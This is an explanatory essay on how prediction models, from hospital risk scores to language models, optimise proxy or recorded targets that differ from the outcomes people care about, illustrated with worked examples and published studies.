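If b and c have opposite signs, both terms add to the error. If b is 0, the error still rises by c², as it did when a vocabulary test improved the prediction of gunnery grades but worsened the prediction of gunnery. If b and c have the same sign, the input reduces the error only when b is more than half the size of c. For c = 0.4, the error rises by 0.08 if b is 0.1, and falls by 0.16 if b is also 0.4.

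If the proxy is the true outcome plus independent noise, b equals c and the change is −c². An extra input can then only help, as the conventional advice assumes. The advice fails when the inputs can predict the proxy's errors.

In practice, developers can calculate c from their records but not b, because they never observe the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrated this with 25,918 felony arrests from a large US county. They compared two models that predicted rearrest from age and past arrests. Only one also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. Because they had no record of actual offending, they simulated it under a range of assumptions. The model without location was better if people in heavily policed areas offended less than others with the same age and record, and the model with location was better if they offended sufficiently more. The researchers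 could not tell from the arrest data which assumption was true. Many commonly used risk tools leave location out.

The health-cost data allow a more direct test because they include later illness. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict cost, using a synthetic version of the hospital's records that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. One model used 150 inputs, including past spending and demographic details, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. They counted how many of the patients each model would enrol had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The smaller model enrolled more of these patients whatever the size of the programme, and it also enrolled more Black patients. Both models were trained on the same unsatisfactory label, but the smaller one had no data on past spending, so it could predict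 future spending only from current health.

*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) extends this approach to inputs such as text. Experts list criteria that bear on the real outcome, and the model's only input is how each case does on those criteria. This limits what the model can learn from a biased label, but the method relies on the experts to choose the right criteria.

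### When a stand-in is good enough

Developers still need proxies, because nobody can measure health directly as a single quantity and no database lists every crime. Obermeyer and colleagues themselves used proxies (diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure readings) to expose the faults of the cost label. Without a model trained on an imperfect target, the decision often falls to a person whose judgement is also imperfect. The 1.3% of patients who enrolled in the hospital's programme accounted for 3.3% of all active chronic conditions. Choosing the same number of patients by highest predicted cost would have covered 4.7%, and choosing them by predicted chronic conditions would have covered 7.6%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the doctors, since eligibility rules also affected enrolment and doctors may have known things that weren't in the records. Still, on this measure even the cost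 model did better than the existing process, although the patients it chose would have been 17.2% Black, against 19.2% in the real programme.

A proxy is adequate if training on it would lead to the same decisions as training on the true quantity. This holds if the gap between the two has the same average for every combination of inputs. The proxy can then be noisy or uniformly too low, and a model with enough data will still rank the cases correctly. When only the order matters, the average gap can vary, as long as cases with a higher average on the proxy also have a higher average on the true quantity. For example, if spending had been half of need for everyone, a model trained on spending would have picked the right patients.

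Spending fails this condition because the amount the health system spends on an illness varies with the patient's access to care, and the inputs contain information about that access. In the label experiment, the Black share of selected patients went from 14.1% to 26.7%. If the gap between cost and illness had been unrelated to the inputs, the models would have selected much the same patients.

A proxy can correlate strongly with the true quantity and still be a poor guide to a particular decision. Healthcare costs and health needs are highly correlated across patients in general, since sick people use more care. But that correlation mostly reflects the large difference between the healthy and the very ill, and a programme with room for 3% of patients has to choose among people who are all quite ill. There, a moderate difference in spending between equally sick patients can decide who gets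 a place.

Common fairness tests may not show whether a proxy is valid either. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) points out that an algorithm can meet criteria for equal treatment of groups and still predict the wrong quantity, as the health score did when tested against cost. It also cites research that questions arrest as a proxy for offending because the relation between the two differs by race. Tests of a proxy's validity, described in a later section, apply to the proxy as people use it at the time. A proxy that is adequate for ranking patients may become much less adequate once somebody optimises hard for it.

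How much a developer can do about a proxy depends on whether the true quantity is unobservable or merely missing from the dataset. In the health case, the hospital's records already contained a much better label, and developers could use it without a new training method. For crime, any label drawn from police records will reflect what the police did. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest that where the true outcome is measurable but expensive, developers should collect it for a small part of the population. Even if that sample is too small to train a model, developers can use it to check which inputs improve predictions of the true outcome and which improve only predictions of the proxy.

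## What if the outcome that matters depends on the decision the model informs?

Unlike in the health-cost case, the records sometimes contain no better label. What happens to a patient, borrower or defendant depends partly on what somebody decides to do about them. The person making the next decision wants to know what would happen under each option, but the records show only what happened under the option somebody chose in each past case.

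### Pneumonia and asthma

In 1995 Rich Caruana worked on software to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital and which to treat as outpatients. He trained a neural network on past patients to predict who would die. Its AUC was 0.86, which means that if we pick at random one patient who died and one who survived, there is an 86% chance that the network gave the one who died a higher risk. Guessing would score 0.5.

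A second program, trained on the same data, produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The doctors' likely explanation was that they gave more care to pneumonia patients with a history of asthma, often sending them straight to intensive care, which brought their death rate below that of pneumonia patients overall. A hospital that relied on the network could have sent home some of the patients intensive care had been keeping alive.

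Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, uses this case to argue that even perfect labels can record the wrong quantity. There is no reason to think the deaths were miscounted, and death was the outcome the doctors cared about. But the labels recorded deaths under the care patients received, while a doctor deciding on admission needs to know how patients would fare if they all received the same care. That is a counterfactual outcome, the outcome a patient would have had under a different decision. A developer who has used cost as a proxy for illness can look for a better label. Here the label and the target both concern death, and the hospital could only have collected the missing outcomes by withholding special treatment from people with asthma.

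More records from the same hospital would not have revealed the problem, because the hospital would have kept treating asthma patients the same way. Tal adds that neither a different measure of fit nor a standard fairness test would have revealed it. It came to light because one program's rules were readable and the doctors knew enough to explain the odd rule.

One objection is that machine learning was never meant to predict counterfactuals, so a model that correctly predicts real deaths is accurate. Tal replies that a label is only a stand-in for what the user wants to know, and compares models to atomic clocks. The official definition of the second refers to an undisturbed caesium atom, which no laboratory has. Physicists therefore treat no clock as perfectly accurate. They estimate how far each clock's conditions depart from the definition and include the remaining uncertainty when they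 report its accuracy. Tal wants developers to report a model's accuracy in the same way, relative to the target decision makers have in mind.

The objection has some merit as a point about the word "accurate", but it doesn't help a doctor decide whom to admit. The comparison with clocks may still be too hopeful, because physicists have a good theory of how a magnetic field disturbs caesium, while hospitals rarely know so precisely why doctors treated one patient and not another.

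### Three targets in one set of records

"The same care for everyone" also leaves open which care. Suppose the choice is simply whether to treat. Each patient then has two possible outcomes, Y(1) with treatment and Y(0) without it, and the record shows only one of them. If E stands for the average over patients with the same inputs X, a model could aim at any of three quantities:

- E[Y | X] is the expected recorded outcome, under whatever mixture of treatment past patients received.
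- E[Y(0) | X] is the expected outcome without intervention, or baseline risk.
- E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X] is the benefit of intervening, when Y is something bad such as death.

Ordinary training on all the records estimates the first. In the invented example below, chance decides who gets treatment within each group.

| Group | Mortality untreated | Mortality treated | Share treated | Recorded mortality | Deaths prevented per 100 treated |
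|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 5% | 90% | 6.5% | 15 |
| B | 10% | 4% | 10% | 9.4% | 6 |
| C | 40% | 39% | 50% | 39.5% | 1 |

Group A resembles the asthma patients. Its members have a 20% risk of death without treatment, but doctors treat nine in ten of them, so recorded mortality is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%, the lowest of the three groups. From highest to lowest, the groups rank C, B, A by recorded mortality; C, A, B by baseline risk; and A, B, C by benefit from treatment.

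The choice of ranking affects how many people die. Suppose each group has 100 patients and the hospital can treat 150 patients in total, the same number that the doctors treated.

| Who gets the 150 treatments | Expected deaths among 300 patients |
|---|---|
| Highest recorded mortality first (all of C, half of B) | 66 |
| Highest baseline risk first (all of C, half of A) | 61.5 |
| The doctors' existing choices | 55.4 |
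| Largest benefit first (all of A, half of B) | 52 |

Using a model that predicts recorded mortality perfectly would lead to about eleven more deaths than leaving the decisions to the doctors whose records it learned from. Its predictions are correct only while the doctors keep making the decisions, but the hospital would use it to change those decisions.

### Learning from untreated patients

A developer who wants baseline risk can train on untreated patients alone. This works if both of these equalities hold:

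E[Y | X, untreated] = E[Y(0) | X, untreated] = E[Y(0) | X]

Liu and colleagues set out the assumptions this kind of reasoning needs. The first equality requires consistency, which means that an untreated person's recorded outcome is the Y(0) the developer has in mind. To estimate Y(1), the developer must define treatment equally clearly. Supervised release before trial, for instance, means electronic monitoring in Cook County, Illinois, but a pilot programme in Queens, New York, provided counsellors and social services. A related assumption is that one person's outcome does not depend on how others are treated. This assumption fails for an infectious disease.

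The second equality requires unconfoundedness, which means that among people with the same inputs, whether they are treated is unrelated to how they would fare without treatment. Suppose half of group A would have 30% mortality without treatment and the other half 10%, and doctors can tell the two halves apart by looking at the patients, but the records don't capture what they see. If the few patients they leave untreated all come from the lower-risk half, recorded mortality among the untreated will be 10% instead of the 20% that the whole group would have without treatment, and group A will look no riskier than group B. A randomised trial rules this out by assigning treatment at random, but nobody can tell from ordinary records whether it has happened.

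There must also be some untreated people for every combination of inputs, an assumption known as overlap. If a hospital sent every pneumonia patient with asthma to intensive care, its records would contain no information about how such patients do without intensive care, no matter how many years the records covered.

To estimate the benefit of treatment, a developer needs all of this for treated patients as well. The estimated benefit is the difference between two estimates, each with its own error. Liu and colleagues consider benefit much harder to estimate than baseline risk. Nobody can check the estimate against individual records, because no patient's record shows the outcome both with and without treatment.

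Predicting the recorded outcome requires none of these assumptions, which may be one reason Liu and colleagues find that it is more common. It does require the treatment policy to stay the same. Liu and colleagues cite Koepke and Robinson's warning about "zombie predictions", in which a tool trained on data from before a reform overestimates the risk of defendants who now benefit from it.

### When some cases have no outcome

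The pneumonia patients all had labels, although under different care. Other records have no label for some cases, such as applicant D, whom the firm never hired. A lender learns about defaults only from people who received a loan. This is the selective labels problem, which *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes from the effects of an intervention on the outcome. Decision makers also often have information that the model lacks, such as a test result a doctor has just received.

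*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* shows how this extra knowledge can reverse a model's ranking. The study concerns acute coronary syndrome. Some forms are visible on an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, but others, such as unstable angina, can occur with a normal ECG. Doctors confirm the diagnosis with an invasive test of the heart's arteries, and they decide whom to test using the ECG as well as symptoms and blood results.

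In an invented example, 1,000 patients have a normal ECG and 1,000 have an abnormal one. In each group, 100 patients have a form of the disease that the ECG cannot detect. Another 200 in the abnormal group have a form that it can detect. Doctors test 800 randomly chosen patients from the abnormal group for the disease. In the normal group, they test only the 180 patients with worrying symptoms, who are 90 of the 100 with the disease and 90 of the 900 without it.

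| | Disease rate among tested patients | Disease rate among untested patients |
|---|---|---|
| Normal ECG | 50% | 1.2% |
| Abnormal ECG | 30% | 30% |

A model trained on the tested patients will learn that a normal ECG signals more danger than an abnormal one. This is true among tested patients because doctors who tested someone despite a normal ECG had another reason to worry. But it is badly wrong for untested patients, the group the hospital would most like the model to screen.

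The researchers looked for this pattern in a public dataset from an American emergency department. In 2,437 visits the patient had the invasive test within ten days, and in 65,854 the patient had neither that nor a stress test. They trained each of three existing ECG models on the tested patients to predict who would then receive a stent or bypass surgery. Among tested patients the models had AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770. Untested patients had no such label, so the researchers checked how well the models predicted who had a major cardiac event or died within 30 days. The AUCs for these patients were 0.381 to 0.478, worse than guessing.

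They then trained separate models for different forms of the disease on a Chinese dataset in which every patient had undergone the invasive test, and applied them to the untested American patients. The model for acute blockage of an artery, which usually shows on an ECG, had an AUC of 0.709. The share of patients who had a cardiac event rose from 2.7% in the tenth with the lowest scores to 30.5% in the tenth with the highest. The model for unstable angina had an AUC of 0.310, and the share fell from 34.3% in its lowest-scoring tenth to 5.7% in its highest. A model trained on all forms together had an AUC of 0.517, close to guessing, although doctors might well have considered that label the most complete.

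These results fit the mechanism but don't prove that it caused the whole reversal. A cardiac event is only a rough sign of missed disease, since it can have other causes and many missed cases never lead to one. Among tested American patients, the unstable angina model also tended to give lower scores to those who had cardiac events than to those who didn't (AUC 0.402). One possible reason is that the model learned to give low scores to people having heart attacks, since its training data included them among the patients without unstable angina.

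The study's simulation isolates the mechanism better. When 70% of cases were undetectable from the model's input and testing was strongly targeted, the AUC among untested patients was 0.38, even when the researchers used exact probabilities, which removes any error from limited data. The usual correction is to give extra weight to tested patients who resemble untested ones. Weights based on the model's input alone did not change the AUC. Weights that also used the doctors' extra information raised it to 0.64, and so did training only on the detectable form of the disease. Training on the detectable form is easier because it needs only a more specific label, but the resulting model does not predict the undetectable form.

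### Predictions that change their own outcomes

The decisions discussed so far were already in the records. Once people start using a model, its predictions influence new decisions and therefore new outcomes. Researchers call such predictions performative. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a bank that charges a higher interest rate to an applicant with a high predicted risk of default. The higher payments can cause the default. A prediction can also prevent the predicted outcome, as when a hospital gives extra help to a patient with a high predicted risk of returning after discharge.

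van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that a model can harm patients while its AUC improves. In their hypothetical case, a medical centre wants to reduce overtreatment with radiotherapy among people with end-stage cancer. It trains a model to predict six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and gives radiotherapy only to patients with good predicted survival. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws it from the patients whom it was helping most.

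Suppose there are 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast ones, and radiotherapy raises survival from 65% to 70% for slow tumours and from 30% to 50% for fast ones. When everyone received it, 70 patients with slow tumours and 50 with fast tumours survived, and the model's AUC was 0.60. Under the new policy, 70 patients with slow tumours and 30 with fast tumours survive, and the AUC is 0.70. Twenty more people have died, all with a poor prognosis, so the model now seems better at predicting who will survive.

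Checking calibration would reveal a change here, because the model predicts 50% survival for fast tumours and only 30% survive. But a helpful model can also lose calibration. If doctors successfully treat every patient with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, fewer of those patients will have one than predicted. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model which is well calibrated both on the old records and after doctors start using it is useless for the decision, because it has not changed anyone's chances. Their proofs assume a single yes-or-no input and a past policy of treating everyone or no one, so real cases will be more complicated. But even the simple case shows that a hospital cannot judge a model's effect on patients from its accuracy alone.

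Retraining can make the problem permanent. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that guides the use of ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Hospitals withhold ECMO when predicted survival is below 10%. The model predicts 9% survival for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so they no longer receive ECMO, and they die. The next version is trained on these deaths and predicts 0%. ECMO may have improved in the meantime, but the new data can't show this because they include no transplant patients who received it.

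The three-group example also settles on a poor policy, though less dramatically. If treatment goes first to the groups with the highest recorded mortality, the next year's records will show 39% for C, 20% for A and 7% for B. Retraining the model on that year's records moves A ahead of B, which prevents some deaths. The year after, the figures are 39%, 12.5% and 10%, and the order no longer changes. The model's predictions are now accurate every year, but 61.5 people die each year, compared with 52 under the best policy.

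*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prognosis. Both approaches require that doctors still treat some of these patients. It may also be hard to tell which outcomes a prediction has influenced. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (Mertens, 2024) distinguishes predictions that change an outcome from those that change only how it comes about. If a patient dies after doctors withdraw treatment, the record doesn't show whether the patient would have died anyway.

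Balcarcel and colleagues recommend trials that randomly assign whole hospitals or units to use a model or not, then compare patient outcomes. Such trials are slow and expensive, and clinical practice may have changed by the time they finish. Balcarcel and colleagues also favour models that predict the outcome under a stated treatment. Their least preferred option is to ignore treatment in the model and hope that the feedback is too small to matter.

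### Do accurate risk scores lead to better decisions?

Predicting risk is enough when people already know what acting will achieve. In 2015, Kleinberg and colleagues gave the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. An umbrella doesn't affect whether it rains, and people know it will keep them dry if it does, so a forecast is enough to decide. Liu and colleagues suggest that a Los Angeles programme may be a similar case. It uses predictions of homelessness to offer people a sizeable cash subsidy, and targeting those at highest risk makes sense if the money works very well for almost everyone at risk.

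In other cases, choosing people by risk assumes that those at highest risk benefit most. Use of the health-cost algorithm, for example, rested on the assumption that the neediest patients would gain most from extra care. The evidence for this is mixed. An American programme scored people claiming unemployment benefits on how long they were likely to stay on them, and required those with high scores to use employment and training services. According to Liu and colleagues, a 2003 study by Black and others found that one state's model predicted time on benefits better than other states' models, but that its predictions were generally unrelated to how much the services helped. Choosing people by that score would do little to find those who benefit.

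In Cook County, officials used a chart that recommended supervised release for defendants with risk scores above certain thresholds. Liu and colleagues estimate that supervision reduced missed court dates somewhat more among higher-risk defendants, so risk partly indicated who would benefit. But the effect also varied by race among defendants at the same level of risk, and it was larger on average for White non-Hispanic defendants. They caution that their analysis is too limited to support firm policy recommendations.

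Studies of whole programmes have also had mixed results. In a six-year randomised trial, a data-driven advising programme at Georgia State University raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. An observational study of Wisconsin's system for predicting which pupils would drop out found weak effects or none. The Georgia trial is the stronger evidence because it was randomised, but it tested the prediction and the advice together, and the advice may have produced most of the gain. In intensive care, Balcarcel and colleagues report that few models have improved patients' outcomes despite extensive research.

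Predicting the benefit doesn't guarantee success either. In another trial that Liu and colleagues describe, researchers gave randomly selected caseworkers a tool that recommended the employment programme with the largest estimated effect for each jobseeker, but the caseworkers largely ignored it.

Individual predictions may also be unnecessary. In *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2024) compare them with a simpler policy based on averages for whole schools, hospitals or neighbourhoods. In their mathematical model, individual prediction does better only when these units differ little and the budget is large. If most struggling pupils attend a few schools, for example, a city with little money can help those schools without making predictions about each pupil.

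There can still be good reasons to choose by baseline risk. It is easier to estimate, and many people think the worst off should come first, even if others would gain more. Liu and colleagues accept this as a moral argument but want institutions to make it openly instead of assuming that help is most effective in the riskiest cases. In the three-group example, putting group C first would mean using 100 treatments to prevent one death.

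### The case against predictive optimisation

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan use "predictive optimization" for systems that predict a person's future with machine learning and use the prediction to make a decision about that person. They argue that such systems should be considered illegitimate until the developers show otherwise. At present, they say, mostly civil society groups have to prove harm.

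"Against Predictive Optimization" first argues that good predictions may not lead to good decisions. A student may have a high predicted risk of dropping out because she plans to move to another city, and extra tutoring will not keep her. The paper also argues that the target rarely matches the goal, that the training data rarely match the setting where people use the system, and that life outcomes are hard to predict. Its other objections are that technical fixes cannot remove the unequal effects on different groups, that people have little chance to contest a decision, and that people change their behaviour to get a better score. Some of these problems have individual remedies, but the remedies need experiments, local data or staff to hear appeals, which reduce the savings that made automation appealing in large part.

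The authors collected 47 possible examples from 387 articles, papers and web pages, and chose eight with serious consequences, including tools for bail, hiring, credit and child protection. They found some evidence of all seven problems in each of the eight. Only 22 of the 56 combinations of problem and system are supported by concrete evidence about the system itself. The other 34 are supported by partial or circumstantial evidence, such as studies of similar systems, partly because some developers disclose so little. This evidence seems enough to justify asking developers for more, but it does not establish that each system does more harm than whatever it replaced. The authors accept that the standard should depend on the stakes, and that a travel agency may use predictions to choose who receives its advertisements.

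Kleinberg and colleagues thought that many important policy problems were umbrella-like, but Wang and her co-authors say they found no case in their analysis where a prediction alone was enough to identify the best intervention. The Los Angeles programme might be a counterexample, but only if the subsidy works as well as its supporters hope.

A common reply is that human decision makers also follow objectives, often unstated ones. *Against Predictive Optimization* grants much of this, noting that human judgement is inconsistent, costly and biased, and does not require anyone to spell out their goals. The goals behind official rules are often vague too, and few agencies test whether the rules achieve them. A model at least has a written target that outsiders can examine, which is how Obermeyer and colleagues traced a disparity to the cost label.

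But an unstated objective may be better than a stated one. The doctors in the three-group example never wrote down a target, yet they came closer to the largest possible benefit than either risk model did, because they treated most of group A. Other doctors might do much worse. To know which approach is better, we have to compare the outcomes of doctors' decisions with the outcomes of decisions based on a model. Past records are often a poor basis for this because they don't show what would have happened under other decisions.

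Wang and her co-authors propose one alternative that would help to supply those outcomes. Where places are scarce and predictions weak, they suggest a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. They offer it as a more honest way to deal with uncertainty, but it would also work as a randomised trial. Chance alone would decide which entrants got a place, so an agency that followed up both winners and losers could estimate the baseline risk and the benefit.

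## What is a language model trained to reproduce, and what is it built for?

A chatbot writes an answer one token at a time, using a language model's predictions to choose each token and adding it to the passage before choosing the next. Companies build chatbots to give correct and useful answers, so that is roughly the intended target. The trained target in pretraining is just the next token of the text. The two targets often agree because much of what people write is correct and useful, but it is fairly easy to predict from the loss function where they will differ.

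### What pretraining rewards

Take a single context, such as a question. Let p(x) be the share of texts in which the continuation x follows that context, and let q(x) be the probability that the model gives to x. The average loss is the cross-entropy, written here for any number of outcomes instead of two,

−Σ p(x) ln q(x)

where Σ means a sum over all possible continuations. It splits into two parts:

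cross-entropy = −Σ p(x) ln p(x) + Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x))

The first part is the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable the continuation is, and the model cannot change it. The second part is the divergence of the model from the text. It is never negative, because ln z is at most z − 1 for any positive number z. Putting z = q(x)/p(x) gives

−divergence = Σ p(x) ln(q(x)/p(x)) ≤ Σ (q(x) − p(x)) = 0

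with equality only when q and p are the same. The best possible model therefore gives every continuation the probability that it has in the text. Nothing in the formula depends on whether a continuation is true.

Suppose 70% of the texts that answer some question repeat a misconception and 30% give the right answer.

| Model's probability for the misconception | Cross-entropy | Divergence from the text |
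|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.11 | 1.50 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| 70% | 0.61 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.93 | 0.32 |

The model that nearly always gives the right answer has the highest loss in the table. The optimal model gives the misconception a probability of 0.7, so a chatbot that samples from it will be wrong 70% of the time, and one that always outputs the most probable answer will be wrong every time. Training on more text of the same kind would only make the estimate of 0.7 more precise.

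Mistakes that writers make independently do less harm. If each writer has a 60% chance of getting a sum right, and the wrong answers are scattered, the right answer is the most common one. A chatbot that outputs the most probable answer will get every such sum right and so do better than any of the writers.

The optimal probability also depends on the context. If only 5% of medical textbooks repeat the misconception, the same model should give it a probability of about 0.05 when the question appears in a medical textbook. A model may therefore give a false answer in one context and the true one in another.

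### Better prediction and worse answers

Researchers found examples of this in the models of 2021 and 2022. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans wrote TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly, to measure what they called imitative falsehoods, false answers that a model gives because they are likely continuations in its training text. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones. The comparison was somewhat biased against the larger models, because the researchers had dropped some questions that GPT-3, a large model, answered correctly.

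OpenAI's 2021 paper on Codex, a model for writing computer code, reported a similar effect. Codex wrote worse code when the code in its prompt contained subtle bugs. For a model that predicts text, this is correct behaviour. Suppose half of all programmers are careful and put a bug in 2% of their functions, while the other half are careless and put one in 20%. The chance of a bug in the next function is 11% if we know nothing about the programmer. If the previous function has a bug, the programmer is probably a careless one, and the chance rises to 18%. A model that is better at recognising bugs will make this inference more reliably, so its predictions will contain more bugs when they follow buggy code.

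A year later, OpenAI's InstructGPT paper stated that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. The researchers trained GPT-3 further on demonstrations and human preferences. People who compared the answers preferred those of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and predicted text much better.

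Post-training of this kind is now standard, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) notes that it has made models less likely to repeat common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. But a higher TruthfulQA score does not always mean a more useful model. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that truthfulness and informativeness can vary independently on that test. For example, a model that declined every question would avoid false statements without being any help. Developers can also reward a model for writing code that passes a set of tests, and code that continues an existing bug will usually fail them.

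### Does predicting human text limit a model to human ability?

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that training on human text does not limit a model to the abilities of the people who wrote it, because text can be harder to predict than to write. For example, anyone can write down the product of two large primes followed by the primes themselves, by choosing the primes first and multiplying them, but a model would have to factorise the product to predict the primes. Similarly, a model has to predict a paper's results section from its methods section, whereas the scientists who wrote it could observe the results. Yudkowsky concluded that language models are predictors rather than imitators, as they are sometimes called, and that their training task is harder than being a human.

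His examples, and more modestly the example of the sums, show that the loss keeps rewarding improvement beyond human ability. But critics replied that we can infer little about what a limited model will learn from what its loss would reward. People would gain a great deal from predicting lottery numbers, and they can't do it. Training will mostly improve what is common and easy to learn, and some invented figures suggest how weak the pressure to factorise would be. Suppose one token in a billion belongs to a list of primes, and that factorising would take the model from guessing among 1,000 possible tokens to certainty. That cuts the loss on the token by 6.9 and the average loss by 0.0000000069. Cutting the loss by just 0.001 on a tenth of all tokens would lower the average by more than 10,000 times as much.

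Critics also objected to comparing the model's task with being human. Human brains plausibly learn in part by predicting sensory input, and nobody could do that perfectly either. To compare the two tasks, we would need a standard of performance for each. GPT-4 would fail at much of what people do, even though it predicts text better than they can. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only that being human is not enough to do the model's task. That weaker claim seems right, and he needs no stronger one to answer the argument from imitation.

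The pseudonymous writer janus had proposed another description in 2022, in which a pretrained model is a simulator. On this account, the model is like the laws of physics, and the characters who speak in its text are like objects that obey those laws. The account fits the cross-entropy result well. An optimal model continues a quack's leaflet as the quack would and a textbook as its author would, so it makes little sense to ask whether the model agrees with the quack or the textbook's author.

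Yudkowsky rejected the word "simulator" too, but this disagreement may be mostly about wording. People use "GPT" both for a function that gives probabilities for the next token and for the process of repeatedly sampling from that function. We can call the function a predictor and still call the sampling process a simulator.

A more serious objection is that, as it writes, a model may drift away from the kind of text it trained on. A chatbot that analyses a chess game may write that the queen has been captured when it hasn't. Chess books seldom contain that mistake, so the model must continue a text unlike any it trained on, and it may drift further with each move. Others doubt that this is a special problem, because users' prompts are also unlike most training text, and because a model can correct its mistakes, as people do when they write.

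### When an early token depends on a later one

In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) calculated that if each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer has an 87% chance of containing at least one error. They did not think this was the main problem, since a separate program could check for errors and go back. The calculation also assumes that training has produced a model that predicts each token well, and they designed an easy task on which training failed to produce such a model.

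The task uses a diagram of numbered points, with several arms leading out from a central point. The prompt lists all the links in random order, then gives the centre and the end point of one arm, and the model must write out the route between them. If the arms run 7–12–40–3 and 7–55–21–88 and the goal is 88, the answer is 7, 55, 21, 88. The only difficult step is choosing 55 over 12, which requires looking ahead to where each arm ends or working back from 88. After that, the model can look up each next number, because only one link leads on from 55 and one from 21.

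Standard training uses teacher forcing, in which the model sees the correct answer up to the token it has to predict. It can therefore learn to predict 21 and 88 by looking up a link, without learning to plan. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from his trainer. Once the model has learned the cheat, only the difficult step still adds to the loss. That step is hard to learn because the model has to combine several operations correctly before its predictions improve at all. With 10 candidate operations at each of 5 stages, there are 100,000 combinations, and a nearly right combination does not lower the loss.

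The average score can hide this failure. With two arms of five steps each, a model that guesses the first step and looks up the rest predicts 90% of tokens correctly under teacher forcing, but reaches the goal only half the time.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer, a larger pretrained one (GPT-2 Large) and Mamba, which has a different architecture. Each model trained on up to 200,000 diagrams until it fitted them perfectly. On new diagrams of the same shape, the models did about as well as choosing an arm at random. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, even if it did not lead to the goal.

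The failure disappeared when Bachmann and Nagarajan trained the models to write the route backwards from the goal, so that every step was a simple look-up. Even models trained from scratch then learned the task, so the architecture did not cause the failure. They also tried hiding the earlier part of the answer during training, which forces a model to predict the whole route from the prompt. With this "teacherless" method, the models usually could not fit even the training data, though on some easier diagrams they learned to solve new examples as well. The later study *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also notes that the method did not work consistently. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes how the failure can lead to further errors in use, because a model that has not learned the difficult step will probably get it wrong and must then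 continue from its own mistake.

These experiments are good evidence that next-token training can miss an easy solution, and Bachmann and Nagarajan's argument implies that the cheat would remain available even with unlimited data of the same kind. The experiments are much weaker evidence of how often this happens with ordinary text. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that it affects stories, where an author may have to settle a character's past before writing the opening conflict, but they admit that this is hard to test. A model that writes out its working before its answer can do the backward search in the working, which makes the first step of the answer easy. Such models may avoid the problem, provided that something in their training rewards useful working.

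### False statements from true text

Removing the misconceptions described earlier from the training text would stop a model from repeating them. But Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show that a model can produce falsehoods even if everything it trained on was true. Their main concern is hallucination, in which a model confidently states plausible falsehoods. In November 2025 they asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT incorrectly offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as a common meaning, and Claude and DeepSeek gave two other incorrect expansions.

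For example, suppose a text gives the birthday of someone the training data never mentioned. The best a model can do is give each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365, for a loss of 5.9. A model that put 99% of its probability on "I don't know" would have a loss of 10.5 whenever the text did state a date. If texts nearly always state a date at that point, training will favour the first model. A chatbot that samples from it will write a date in the right format and be wrong 364 times out of 365.

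Kalai and colleagues generalise this by comparing the task of generating statements with the task of sorting them. Take a mixture that is half true statements and half random false ones, and sort it with the language model by accepting any statement whose probability is above a set threshold. Their theorem is approximately that

share of generated statements that are false ≥ 2 × share of the mixture sorted wrongly

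The exact version subtracts two corrections from the right-hand side. The first is small when there are far more wrong answers than right ones, as with birthdays. The second is small when the model is calibrated in a weak sense, as models trained to minimise cross-entropy tend to be. A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones misclassifies about half of them, so nearly all the birthdays it generates will be false.

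For facts that follow no pattern, a pretrained model should make false statements at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of training facts that appear exactly once. The idea comes from Alan Turing, who used the number of things seen once in a sample to estimate how much remains unseen. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% wrong. This approximation needs a lot of data. Even for a perfectly calibrated model, their formula guarantees a minimum error rate of only 7.7% after a million training examples and 18% after a hundred million.

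Models rarely get the capital of a country wrong, and *PhantomBench* (2026) describes it as well established that models fabricate more about concepts that are rarer in their pretraining data. But models have also often invented references to books and articles, even though most publications appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks are worse at storing titles than a database is. This is plausible, but it means that how often a fact appears is not enough to predict whether a model will get it wrong.

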